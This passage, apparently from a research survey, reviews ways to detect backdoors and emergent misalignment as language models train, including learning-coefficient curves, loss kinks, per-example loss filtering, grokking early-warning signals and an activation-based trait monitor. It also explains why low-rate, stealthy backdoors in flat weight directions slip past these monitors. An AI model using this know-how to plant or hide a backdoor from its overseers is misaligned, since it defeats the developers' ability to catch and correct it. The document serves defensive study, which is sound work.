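Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC through the complete training runs of two models in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned in-context linear regression, where each input lists example pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden linear rule and the model has to predict y for a new x.

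They divided each run into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, where it briefly levels off between one rise or fall and the next. To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked the points where the slope was close to zero. They looked for changes in the model's behaviour or internal structure that coincided with each stage only after they had defined the stages this way.

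| Model | Steps | Change in LLC | Change in test loss | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | Learns common short phrases and uses word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn from context |
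| Language | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | −0.32 | Gives the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | −2.21 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | −0.07 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | −0.05 | Continues to get worse on them, as many weights fall to zero |
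| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | +3.56 | −0.029 | No significant change found |

The regression model is the best evidence that the LLC could detect something the loss does not show. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the test loss improved by only 0.12 while the LLC fell by 56. In the same period, the model became less reliable on inputs outside its usual range, which a tester using typical inputs would have missed. Measures based on second derivatives did not show clear stage boundaries in this model. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the LLC fell partly because the model had stopped using many of its weights, so the fall may reflect those unused weights more than the loss of reliability.

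The experiment has two gaps as a test of a detector. First, the rule for finding plateaus needs checkpoints from both sides of each one, so an engineer watching the run live would recognise a plateau only after it had passed. Second, neither run contains a planted event. Other seeds gave similar stages, so an alarm at every stage boundary would go off about four times in each healthy run of the language model. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages, and a backdoor that changes the model's response to one rare string is a much smaller change.

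As of November 2026, according to Barez and colleagues, nobody had used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

### Single components and single datasets

A change too small to notice in the LLC of the whole model might still show up in a narrower measurement. The *refined LLC* narrows the calculation in two ways. A weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head (a part of the network that moves information between positions in a text). A data-refined LLC computes the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as code. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* also uses the outputs of a simpler one-layer transformer as the data, to measure how tightly that model's abilities constrain the weights.

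Measuring the geometry of each component separately would let a monitor locate a change as well as detect it. Ji and colleagues' work on Pythia-1B is the most detailed check of this idea in a model of that size. They measured the geometry of all 144 components (attention heads and the feed-forward blocks between them) at 154 checkpoints. Their test case was bracket matching, in which the model has to close nested brackets in the right order. They first identified the 26 components that do this task by disabling parts of the network and observing the effect, then checked whether the geometry measurements would have identified the same components and the same moments.

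One test used the total curvature of the loss in each component's weights, which determines the local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate when sampling stays very close to the checkpoint. Changes in this curvature between neighbouring checkpoints only partly tracked changes in how much the component mattered to the task, with a median correlation of 0.51. The correlation was still 0.50 when the component's own importance was replaced with the typical importance across all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared.

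They also traced the sources of each change in a component's curvature. On the median figures, the component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, and the rest came from changes in earlier and later parts of the network. A spike in one head's refined LLC could therefore come from a change elsewhere in the network.

Another version of the estimate, which counts constrained directions instead of summing their curvature, was more specific. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with the component's own importance and 0.13 with the typical trend. But for the 26 bracket-matching components, the correlation with importance was only 0.09. Once such a component had formed, it grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained, so the count hardly changed. A count might therefore reveal a new backdoor circuit as it forms but not the later growth of an existing one.

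The standard sampler moved too far to estimate the LLC properly, but its estimate tracked the model's learning of a quantity useful for the task, the distance back to the last unclosed bracket, with a correlation of 0.46. None of the properly local measures tracked this learning. This result supports treating such estimates as empirical signals that need their own calibration. All these results concern one model and one synthetic task. On brackets in natural text, the agreement between geometry and importance at the final checkpoint fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

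### A change that does not affect measured performance

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the LLC detects a change that performance tests miss, as a backdoor monitor must. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training on rewards instead of example answers) to train agents to play a game in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the games and could be anywhere in the rest.

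The agents typically went through three phases. They first moved up or left at random, then learned to head for the top-left corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on a suitable path. Finally, they learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each switch, regret (the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward) fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply.

When the cheese is in the corner, an agent that heads for the corner and an agent that heads for the cheese both play perfectly. Elliott and colleagues therefore computed the LLC again using only these games, where the last switch does not affect regret. The table gives the average estimates for 23 agents, with the spread between agents in brackets.

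| Phase | LLC on all games | LLC on games with cheese in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves up or left | 31 (3) | 45 (6) |
| Heads for the corner | 107 (16) | 103 (34) |
| Heads for the cheese | 562 (40) | 246 (149) |

The LLC more than doubled on average when the policy changed, while measured performance stayed the same. But the spread of the estimates for cheese-seeking agents, 149, was larger than the rise in the average, 143. A fixed threshold would have missed many of these agents or flagged some that still headed for the corner. The January 2026 version presents the result as a main finding. A later version, with 25 seeds and slightly different settings, reports it in an appendix, which describes the switch as "frequently visible" as a spike or a change of slope and notes that the estimates vary far more than those on all games.

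Elliott and colleagues also ruled out two simple explanations for the main result. The LLC was not just following the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily and showed no steps. It was also not a fixed linear function of regret, since across 23 runs the relation between the LLC and regret differed from one phase change to the next by more than chance would explain (p = 0.0001).

The experiment is only loosely comparable to a backdoor. About two thirds of the training games rewarded the new behaviour, whereas a backdoor may depend on a tiny fraction of the data. The reward also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment does not test an objective change in the sense used here. The researchers chose their main settings so that as many runs as possible would show both switches, which leaves no set of runs without switches for estimating a false alarm rate.

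The LLC drifted downwards late in the second and third phases, while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. A rule that flags abrupt rises would not be triggered by the drift, but one that compares the current LLC with a much earlier value might raise a false alarm.

A linear formula that doesn't use the LLC can also estimate when an agent will stop moving at random. It uses the mix of games and how heavily the reward discounts delay, and it fitted the number of training steps to within 9.1%. In settings this regular, an LLC detector should be compared with a forecast based only on the training recipe.

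### A toy network without the expected jump

A 2026 stress test examined the LLC in runs where the expected transition never happens. A tiny network had to compress several features, each usually absent from the input, into a two-dimensional layer and then reconstruct them. In the textbook version of this run, the network settles on a plateau and then abruptly makes full use of both dimensions. The effective rank of its weights, a measure of how many dimensions they use, jumps from about 1.81 to 2.00.

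Although all 20 seeds had identical settings, only about a quarter followed the textbook course, and about one in five got stuck in a poor solution. In the runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. This is some evidence for the LLC as a detector, since comparing points within a run controls for differences between seeds, but it comes from only about five runs.

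The experimenter then varied how often the features were absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features, one for each dimension, and there was no transition to detect. But the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as it did at 0.7, where there was a clear jump. A detector that treated large drift as a sign of a new circuit would have given its strongest signal at 0.3, the setting with no transition.

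This refutes the claim that LLC drift alone tracks circuit formation, but it does not refute the narrower claim that the LLC is elevated at a clean jump. Even in the textbook runs, the LLC responded to the jump in rank, which came well after the features emerged at around step 700. An engineer using the LLC to detect when the network acquired its features would therefore have been alerted late.

The networks compared for drift were trained on different data, which may explain part of the difference in their drift. Setting a separate threshold for each training recipe could correct for this, but might fail if the data mix changed partway through a run.

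### Which data to use when nobody knows the trigger

Every LLC estimate depends on the data used to compute the loss. In a planted test, the experimenters know the trigger and can include it in that data, but a developer worried about an unknown backdoor cannot.

A clean reference set is the easiest choice, but a successful backdoor leaves the loss on clean data almost unchanged. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a small change of weights in a direction where the clean loss is sharp damages normal performance. A backdoor that used such directions would show up in ordinary tests, so a stealthy one has to sit mostly in directions where the clean loss is flat, which they confirmed in a toy model. Flat directions contribute little or nothing to an LLC computed on clean data, even after the backdoor has occupied them.

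Sharpness measurements on a backdoored image classifier also depend on the data. A model can look flat on clean pictures and sharp on pictures that carry the trigger, so a claim that backdoored models are "sharper" or "flatter" means little unless it specifies the pictures. The argument from flat directions is also inconclusive, because learning something new can disturb the geometry of old behaviour. The cheese-seeking agents showed a rise on games where their performance had not changed. It is unclear whether a backdoor from a few hundred documents would disturb the geometry enough to notice.

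Another option is to estimate the coefficient on the training data, which include any poison. In theory this works at any poison rate, because every constrained direction contributes a full ½ to the estimate in the limit of very large nβ. At practical settings, directions constrained only by rare data contribute little. In the formula that Ji and colleagues use, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ × nβμ/(γ + nβμ). Suppose that only triggered inputs constrain a direction, and that nβμ is 100 times γ on those inputs alone. The direction then contributes 0.495 to an estimate made on those inputs. In a data mix with a poison rate of 0.1%, the average curvature is a thousand times smaller and the contribution falls to 0.045. At 0.00016%, the share of poisoned tokens in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, it is 0.00008.

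Raising nβ would make the estimate count the rare direction again, but also many harmless ones. In Pythia-1B, the estimate kept growing as Ji and colleagues raised the equivalent setting, because there was no clear gap between directions that matter and those that don't. At the upper end of their range, raising the setting a hundredfold increased the estimate about sixteenfold. A backdoor's contribution would then have to be detected against a much larger total and its noise.

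A developer could also compute data-refined LLCs on many narrow datasets, such as shell commands, foreign languages or strings of rare tokens, hoping that one comes close to the trigger. Each dataset needs its own sampling and adds another opportunity for a false alarm. This approach suits an objective change better than a backdoor, because the relevant inputs are easier to guess. For example, a developer who fears that a model is becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests can measure the LLC on such requests. Behavioural tests on the same requests take much less compute, though, so measuring the LLC is worthwhile only if it changes before the behaviour does.

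As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an LLC curve through a training run with a planted backdoor. The experiment is feasible at the scale of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, but it would need shared-prefix forks, with the LLC computed separately on clean data, the training mix and triggered inputs. If only the curve for triggered inputs moved, the LLC would reveal the backdoor only to someone who already knew the trigger. If the clean-data curve also moved, but did not move after a matched harmless change, there would be a case for using the LLC as a detector.

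Sampling around a checkpoint has already helped with a related task, flagging suspicious inputs to a finished model. Keenan and colleagues use the same kind of sampler to draw weight settings near the trained weights. For each setting, they record the loss on a new input, treating the model's original answer as correct, and the loss on a small set of trusted inputs. The two losses tend to rise and fall together if the model handles the new input by its normal mechanisms, but are only weakly related if a backdoor produced the answer. Flatness helps because the sampler moves furthest in flat directions, which are the ones the backdoor depends on.

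On BackdoorBench, a collection of attacks on image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 for defence effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor, including in models trained to hide the backdoor from tools that inspect activations. These results are per input, and the method can flag a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger.

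During training, the poisoned batches contain triggered inputs, so a developer could in principle apply the method to the training examples at each checkpoint and look for a growing group that the trusted set does not explain. Harmless new material, such as text in a language that the trusted set lacks, might look the same. Keenan and colleagues found that their method also picks out inputs that are merely unlike the normal data.

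## Kinks in the loss curve and shifts in model outputs

Estimating the LLC of one checkpoint takes hundreds or thousands of sampling steps. The training loss takes no extra compute, because the training algorithm already calculates it at every step, but most backdoors bend the average loss curve too little to be detected as they form. Researchers have therefore split the loss by example or by class, or tracked the whole distribution of a model's outputs.

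### Kinks, spikes and noise

A kink is a lasting change in the slope of the loss curve. For example, the loss might fall by 0.0001 per step up to step 5,000 and by 0.0003 per step afterwards. A spike is a brief jump in the loss, which then returns to roughly its earlier course. Large runs can produce spikes for harmless reasons. Noise is the scatter from one step to the next, caused by each batch containing different examples.

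Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, date the start of a sudden change with a simple formula. For a curve f and a window of Δ steps, they look for the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the change over the next Δ steps minus the change over the previous Δ steps. On a loss curve, a large negative value marks the start of a faster fall, and a large positive value marks its end. In the example above, with Δ = 100, the value at step 5,000 is −0.03 − (−0.01) = −0.02.

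A one-step spike of height h gives −2h, which looks like a kink unless the monitor averages several readings on each side. If each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the formula's result has a standard deviation of about 2.4σ. A longer window increases a kink's contribution without adding noise, but the monitor must wait Δ steps to compute the value. Every curve has a point where the formula's value is largest, even in a healthy run, so a detector also needs a threshold.

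### How far a backdoor moves the average loss

Developers usually measure a language model's loss in nats. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned that token. A loss of 8 nats means a probability of about 0.0003, and 0.1 nats means about 0.90.

Suppose 0.1% of training examples carry a backdoor, and the loss on them falls from 8 to 0.1 nats as the model learns it. If nothing else changes, the mean loss falls by 0.001 × 7.9, or about 0.008 nats.

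If the loss of a single batch typically differs from the underlying mean by 0.02 nats (the true figure depends on the data and the batch size), the fall is less than half the noise in one batch. Averaging n batches before the change and n after it reduces the noise in the comparison to 0.02 × √(2/n) nats, so the fall is three times the noise once n reaches about 115. A monitor could therefore detect this backdoor if the model learned it suddenly and the rest of the loss stayed flat for 230 batches. If the model took 1,000 steps to learn it, the slope would change by only 0.000008 nats per step, which many harmless changes could also cause.

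In pretraining, the poison rate can be far lower. At the 0.00016% used for Souly and colleagues' largest model, the same fall from 8 to 0.1 nats would lower the mean loss by only about 0.000013 nats. The number of batches needed grows with the inverse square of the poison rate, so it rises to about 45 million. Even with a tenth of the noise, it would take about 450,000 batches, more than three times as many as in Pythia's whole pretraining run.

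The calculation overestimates how far the loss would fall as a model learns some backdoors. For example, no model can predict the random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the loss on them cannot average less than 10.8 nats, however well the model learns when to produce them.

The training loss is a natural baseline for monitors of emergent misalignment because an objective change that affects much of the data can move it visibly. But the loss is an average over the data, so a rare but dangerous behaviour may barely change it.

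### Monitors that see only clean data

The training loss includes the poisoned examples, but developers also track loss and accuracy on held-out data, which normally contain no triggers. Seddik and Seddik found that poison changes clean accuracy only at second order, so these held-out metrics may give a monitor little signal.

Their proof concerns a simple classification problem. The two classes are equally common and have the same bell-shaped distribution, but centred on opposite points. An attacker takes a fraction π of one class (the source), shifts those points by the trigger and relabels them as the other class (the target). The classifier is a single neuron that adds a linear term, a quadratic term along one fixed direction and a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data and training that reaches the exact minimum of the squared error.

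The poison moves the neuron's parameters by an amount proportional to π. If the trigger is hidden (unrelated to the difference between the classes), the classifier becomes slightly more likely to predict the target class. Accuracy on clean inputs therefore falls for the source class and rises by about the same amount for the target class. These shifts nearly cancel in the overall accuracy, leaving a change of order π², so a tenth of the poison causes about a hundredth of the change.

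The cancellation suggests that testers should measure accuracy separately for each class. If clean accuracy is 93.3% and π is 1%, the formulas give a fall of 0.28 percentage points for the source class and an equal rise for the target class. Testers would need about 36,000 clean examples of each class for the gap between the two accuracies to be three times its sampling error. They would also need to know that the accuracies would have been equal without the poison.

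The exact cancellation requires two matched classes, and next-token prediction has no such pair. The theorem also compares only fully trained models, not models partway through training. But a similar argument applies more widely to clean loss. The slope is zero at a minimum of the clean loss, so if poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to π, the clean loss rises only in proportion to π². A language model whose pretraining stops well short of a minimum does not meet this condition, so its clean loss could move in proportion to π in either direction.

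Held-out loss remains a strong rival monitor for changes that damage performance on ordinary text.

### Curves for single examples

A plot of the loss on the poisoned examples alone would show the whole fall from 8 to 0.1 nats. Developers do not know which examples are poisoned, but they may be able to find them if the model learns poisoned examples at a different speed from clean ones.

*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), an early study of how readily models learn backdoors, gave the loss on poisoned examples a weight β and raised it from 0 to 1. It plotted the loss on triggered test inputs against β rather than training time, so each point on the curve represents a separate solution to the training problem. A steep initial fall means that the classifier learns the backdoor easily. The experiments used simple classifiers trained on 1,500 images and larger, pretrained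 image networks. Classifiers learned backdoors more easily with more poisoned data, larger triggers and greater classifier complexity. Computing the curve requires the poisoned examples, so it cannot serve as a monitor for unknown backdoors, but it could help experimenters choose a range of easy and hard planted backdoors for testing a monitor.

Later defences did use learning speed. Some assumed that models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones because a trigger is a simple cue, while others assumed that models learn them more slowly because the trigger conflicts with the natural content of the image. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) found both patterns among seven backdoors in an image classifier. The classifier learned images blended with random noise more slowly than clean images at a low poison rate, but faster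 at a high one.

They therefore looked for examples with unusual loss curves in either direction. Their method, BaDLoss, works as follows:

1. Put 250 examples known to be clean into the training set.
2. Train for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and record the loss on every example after each epoch. Skip any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the recent average, because training on several backdoors at once often causes large spikes.
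3. Compare each example's loss curve with the 50 most similar curves from the known clean examples, and use the average distance as its score.
4. Discard the 40% of examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

Alex and colleagues tested this by planting several backdoors at once in CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (traffic-sign images). BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on GTSRB, compared with averages of 64.5% and 84.3% under the other defences.

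The method has a high false alarm rate per example. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 examples were poisoned, so discarding 40% of the data removes at least 35% of the clean examples. When only one backdoor was present, average accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. The method also discards 40% of a dataset that contains no poison, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether there is a backdoor. Using it as a developmental detector would require counting the examples with unusual curves at each checkpoint and comparing that count with counts from healthy runs.

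An attacker might also choose a trigger and poison rate that make the model learn poisoned examples as fast as clean ones. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn that their method may wrongly discard examples from rare classes.

*GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data for language models using a different per-example signal, the gradient. An example's gradient is the change in the weights that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. Poisoned examples had gradients that were spread more evenly over different directions than clean examples did. The method sets its threshold from the scores of the dataset it is filtering, and it worked across several attacks and poison rates. But computing a separate gradient for every example can take a lot of memory, and the experiments did not cover pretraining.

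Even a perfect list of poisoned examples would not show whether the model had learned the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor on their own but planted a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In their toy model, the poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which feature goes with the planted behaviour, and adding clean examples makes it clear that the feature is the trigger. The loss on poisoned examples could therefore fall because the model has learned to produce the behaviour without tying it to the trigger.

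### Curves for whole classes

Tracking the data by class takes less storage than tracking every example, and it concentrates the poison if the attacker relabels all poisoned examples as one class. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on six backdoors in image classifiers in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. The information bottleneck is the idea that a network learns to discard details of its input while keeping what it needs to predict the answer.

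For each class, Liu and colleagues tracked the mutual information between the input and the last hidden layer, which measures how much that layer reveals about the image. They also tracked the mutual information between the layer and the model's predictions, which they treat as a sign of how certain the predictions are. In an ordinary network, the mutual information between the input and the layer stays constant because tiny differences in the layer's values can identify every image. They therefore added random noise to the layers of the networks they trained, and used a second trained network to estimate the mutual information at selected epochs.

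The first experiments used a small visible patch as the trigger, in a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10. At a poison rate of 10%, the last hidden layer kept more information about images in the target class than about images in other classes. The poisoned images accounted for the whole difference, because the network retained both the trigger and their original content. At a poison rate of 1%, the target class ended up nearly indistinguishable from the others.

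The make-up of the target class helps to explain this. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images. Adding the trigger to 10% of each class and relabelling those images gives a target class of 9,500, of which 5,000, or 53%, are poisoned. If the trigger is added to only 1% of each class, the poisoned share falls to about 9%. Splitting by class concentrates the poison five- to ninefold, but that is not enough if the original rate is very low.

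The type of trigger mattered too. When the attack blended a pattern into the whole image, the network discarded nearly all other information about the poisoned images. The target class as a whole then looked like the other classes, even at a poison rate of 10%. The poisoned images looked very different when Liu and colleagues measured them separately, but a developer would need to know which images were poisoned to do the same. Liu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for a detector based on these curves.

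Language-model pretraining has no target class. Developers could instead split the text by source, language or subject, but an attacker could keep the poisoned share of each group low by spreading the poisoned documents across them.

### Splitting the loss without known groups

Kangaslahti and colleagues use data from the training run to find the groups. They argue that the average loss hides many sudden gains in skill. A single example can depend on several skills, so even its loss curve may look smooth.

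The POLCA method splits the loss by example and by direction in weight space. At each checkpoint, it finds the directions in which the loss curves most sharply and keeps those along which the loss fell over the whole run. It then estimates how much of the change in each example's loss between two checkpoints came from movement along each direction. The estimate is roughly the slope of the example's loss along the direction multiplied by the distance the weights moved along it, with a correction for curvature. Finally, it groups examples whose loss along the same direction falls at the same time.

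In a language model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the ordinary loss curves recovered the positions of the digits in the answer. Grouping the POLCA curves also recovered the skill of carrying a digit. POLCA found interpretable groups in a model trained on English text too.

Poisoned examples that share a trigger might form such a group, but these experiments included no backdoors. POLCA would also have to include enough poisoned examples to form a group. At a poison rate of 0.00016%, a random sample of 100,000 examples contains 0.16 poisoned ones on average. POLCA also uses checkpoints from the whole run to choose its directions, so it would need changes before it could raise an alarm during training. If hidden changes are as common as Kangaslahti and colleagues argue, there may also be too many transitions to sort.

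### A detector tested on grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising training problems to solving new ones, seen in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. It is harmless and experimenters don't plant it, but they can tell precisely when it happens by testing the network on new problems. It is therefore useful for testing whether a detector can give early warning.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, built a detector from the outputs of a two-layer transformer. The network learned addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, in runs of up to 6,000 steps. The detector works in four steps:

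1. Every two training steps, record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This keeps the shape of the distribution, which an average loses.
3. In each window of 500 steps, fit a linear rule for how these quantiles change over time. The residual is the relative size of the error when this rule reconstructs the window.
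4. Raise an alarm if the residual is more than ten times the run's own baseline in two successive windows.

A high residual means the distribution of outputs is changing in a way that a simple linear rule cannot describe. Wang and colleagues defined the onset of grokking as the first step at which accuracy on new problems passed 99%. They tested the detector on held-out seeds, with five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and excluded runs that generalised early. The AUROC was 0.93. The table compares their chosen rule with two others that raise an alarm after a single window.

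| Alarm rule | Grokking runs flagged before onset | Other runs flagged | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The chosen rule detected 80% of the grokking runs, with a false alarm rate of 50% per run. On another group of seeds, with five grokking runs and 11 others, it raised no alarms.

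The AUROC could be good while the alarms were poor because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas alarms also depend on the threshold. Five grokking runs and 12 others make 60 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.93 means that 56 of them were in the right order. At most four of the other runs can therefore have scored above the lowest grokking run, so some threshold would have caught all five grokking runs with no more than four false alarms. But nobody could have identified that threshold without first seeing these runs. Wang and colleagues had fixed theirs by a rule of thumb, and it was too low for one group of seeds and too high for the other.

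AUROC also does not measure when an alarm comes. The reported medians and intervals imply that the detector did raise an alarm on the fifth grokking run, but 226 steps after onset, and that it led onset by 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps on the other four. Those four leads vary widely around their median of 1,068 steps, so an engineer could not rely on having that much time.

The estimates are also uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% intervals are 0.75 to 1.00 for AUROC, 28% to 99.5% for the detection rate, and 21% to 79% for the false alarm rate.

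The AUROC depends heavily on how one turns a run's curve into a single score. When Wang and colleagues scored each run in a related pool of 22 by its highest residual, the AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance. Non-grokking runs can have very high residuals, which is why the alarm rule compares each run with its own baseline. The total size of the weights, a much simpler measure, separated grokking from non-grokking runs well on the same pool, with an AUROC of 0.98, but it was not useful for predicting when a run would grok. In a test that allowed a 50% false alarm rate on other seeds, it raised no alarms before onset, whereas the residual caught three of four grokking runs.

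Weight decay alone, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, might have separated the runs nearly as well. All nine runs with a weight decay of 1 grokked, and only one other run in the two groups of seeds did. A stronger test would use runs with identical settings, of which only some grok.

Another grokking experiment shows that a detector can have a long lead without giving a useful warning. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested signals that raise an alarm when they rise well above their average from an initial baseline period. One signal, computed from the pattern of frequencies in the weights, gave early alarms in all 15 grokking runs of a small network, with a median lead of up to 10,000 steps. But it nearly always fired as soon as the baseline period ended, so the choice of that period determined the lead. It also fired in all five runs that never generalised.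 Of 63 combinations of signal, baseline period and threshold, only one detected grokking early in every grokking run without false alarms. It used the size of the gradient and had a median lead of 2,500 steps. With 63 combinations tried, one could succeed by chance, so this one needs testing on new runs.

Some studies have almost no runs in which a false alarm could occur. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), a signal computed from the loss landscape rose before grokking in 11 of 13 small training runs. Twelve of the 13 runs grokked, leaving only one to estimate the false alarm rate.

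In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) compared the training loss with a signal from inside the network as predictors of when induction heads would form. The experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language, with only the seed changing between runs. The internal signal was the formation of a head that attends to the previous token, which induction heads build on. The runs crossed this signal's threshold in nearly the same order as they formed induction heads, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, had the same correlation. But the internal signal came a median of 975 steps before induction heads formed, while the loss gave a median lead of only 50 steps and one alarm that was 25 steps late, so the loss was detecting a change already in progress.

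Howe also trained 15 networks that could not form induction heads, either because the text contained no repetition or because the network had only one layer. The internal signal raised no false alarms on these. He then designed a second language in which attending to the previous token is useful for reasons other than induction, and the same signal raised false alarms in all ten runs where induction could not form. He eliminated all ten by also requiring an early improvement in the network's ability to copy repeated text. On runs in that language where induction heads did form, the combined rule had a median lead of 1,900 steps.

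## Shifts in internal activations after a change of objective

Howe's early signal for induction heads worked because he knew which component those heads build on. When fine-tuning starts to favour harmful answers, nobody knows in advance which component will change, so researchers track how the model's activations shift overall.

A representation shift is a change in a model's activations on the same inputs between two checkpoints. Let h(k), a vector of a few thousand numbers, be the model's average activation over a fixed set of prompts at checkpoint k. The shift from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint k is Δ = h(k) − h(0). Its size is the length of Δ, and its direction is Δ divided by that length. The shift along any unit vector d is the dot product Δ·d.

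Suppose one direction represents harmlessness and another, at right angles to it, represents formality. One fine-tuning run moves a model's activations by −3 along harmlessness and 4 along formality, and another moves them by 0 and 5. Both shifts have size 5, but only the first run makes the model less harmless. Averaging the activations also hides changes in their spread, which rank statistics measure.

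### The trait-space monitor

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor for emergent misalignment from seven such directions, which represent honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence.

For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. One harmlessness prompt tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its counterpart tells the model to disregard safety and ethics. They combined every system prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations of one layer at the last token of the input, just before the model would start to answer. The trait's direction is the average of the 150 activations under the trait prompts minus the average of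 the 150 under the opposite prompts, rescaled to length 1. They chose a layer where adding these directions to the activations strongly changed the model's answers without making them incoherent. They computed all seven directions from the model before fine-tuning and kept them fixed afterwards.

Every ten training steps, the monitor runs the current checkpoint on 115 prompts about technical, ethical, emotional and everyday matters, including some that pressure the model to agree. None of the prompts mentions the traits. The monitor averages the activations, subtracts the average from step 0 and computes the movement along each of the seven directions, which gives a drift vector. Nghiem and colleagues divide this vector by the size of the model's original average activation, because that size varies about 80-fold between models.

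A regressor, a statistical model that predicts a number, then estimates the misalignment rate from the drift vector. The main version uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The true rate comes from a behavioural test in which GPT-4o judges answers to 72 open-ended questions. It is the share of answers judged misaligned, leaving out refusals, unrelated code and incoherent text. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its true rate is above 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if its estimate is above 6%.

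Calibrating the regressor for one model took 12 labelled runs: three seeds each on bad medical advice, insecure code, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless dataset with some answers to harmful requests. Once calibrated, the regressor needs 115 short passes through the model per checkpoint and no generated text, whereas the behavioural test needs 72 generated answers and 144 calls to the judge. But calibration requires the behavioural test at every checkpoint of those 12 runs, so a developer saves testing compute only after more than a dozen further runs on the same model.

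### The main test

The main test used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma) and three datasets not used in calibration: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences. Each of the 36 LoRA runs made two passes over 1,000 examples and had 13 checkpoints. Each run used only the new data from its first step, with no switch partway through, so the test measured whether the monitor detects misalignment as it develops.

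The table compares the monitor with others that the researchers calibrated on the same runs.

| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One weighted combination of the seven | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Movement along a single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
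| Seven directions of greatest movement in calibration | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the whole shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Training loss performed worst. Of its 40 false alarms, 24 were on the number-sequence runs, which never became misaligned. The level of the loss depends heavily on how predictable the text is, so a rule learned from medical advice and code is unlikely to work on lists of numbers.

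The choice of directions mattered much more than their number. Directions for seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%, while honesty alone missed only 2.8%. But a set of harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which had looked safest on the calibration runs, missed every dangerous checkpoint in the Llama model. The names of the traits are therefore a poor guide to which directions will work on a given model.

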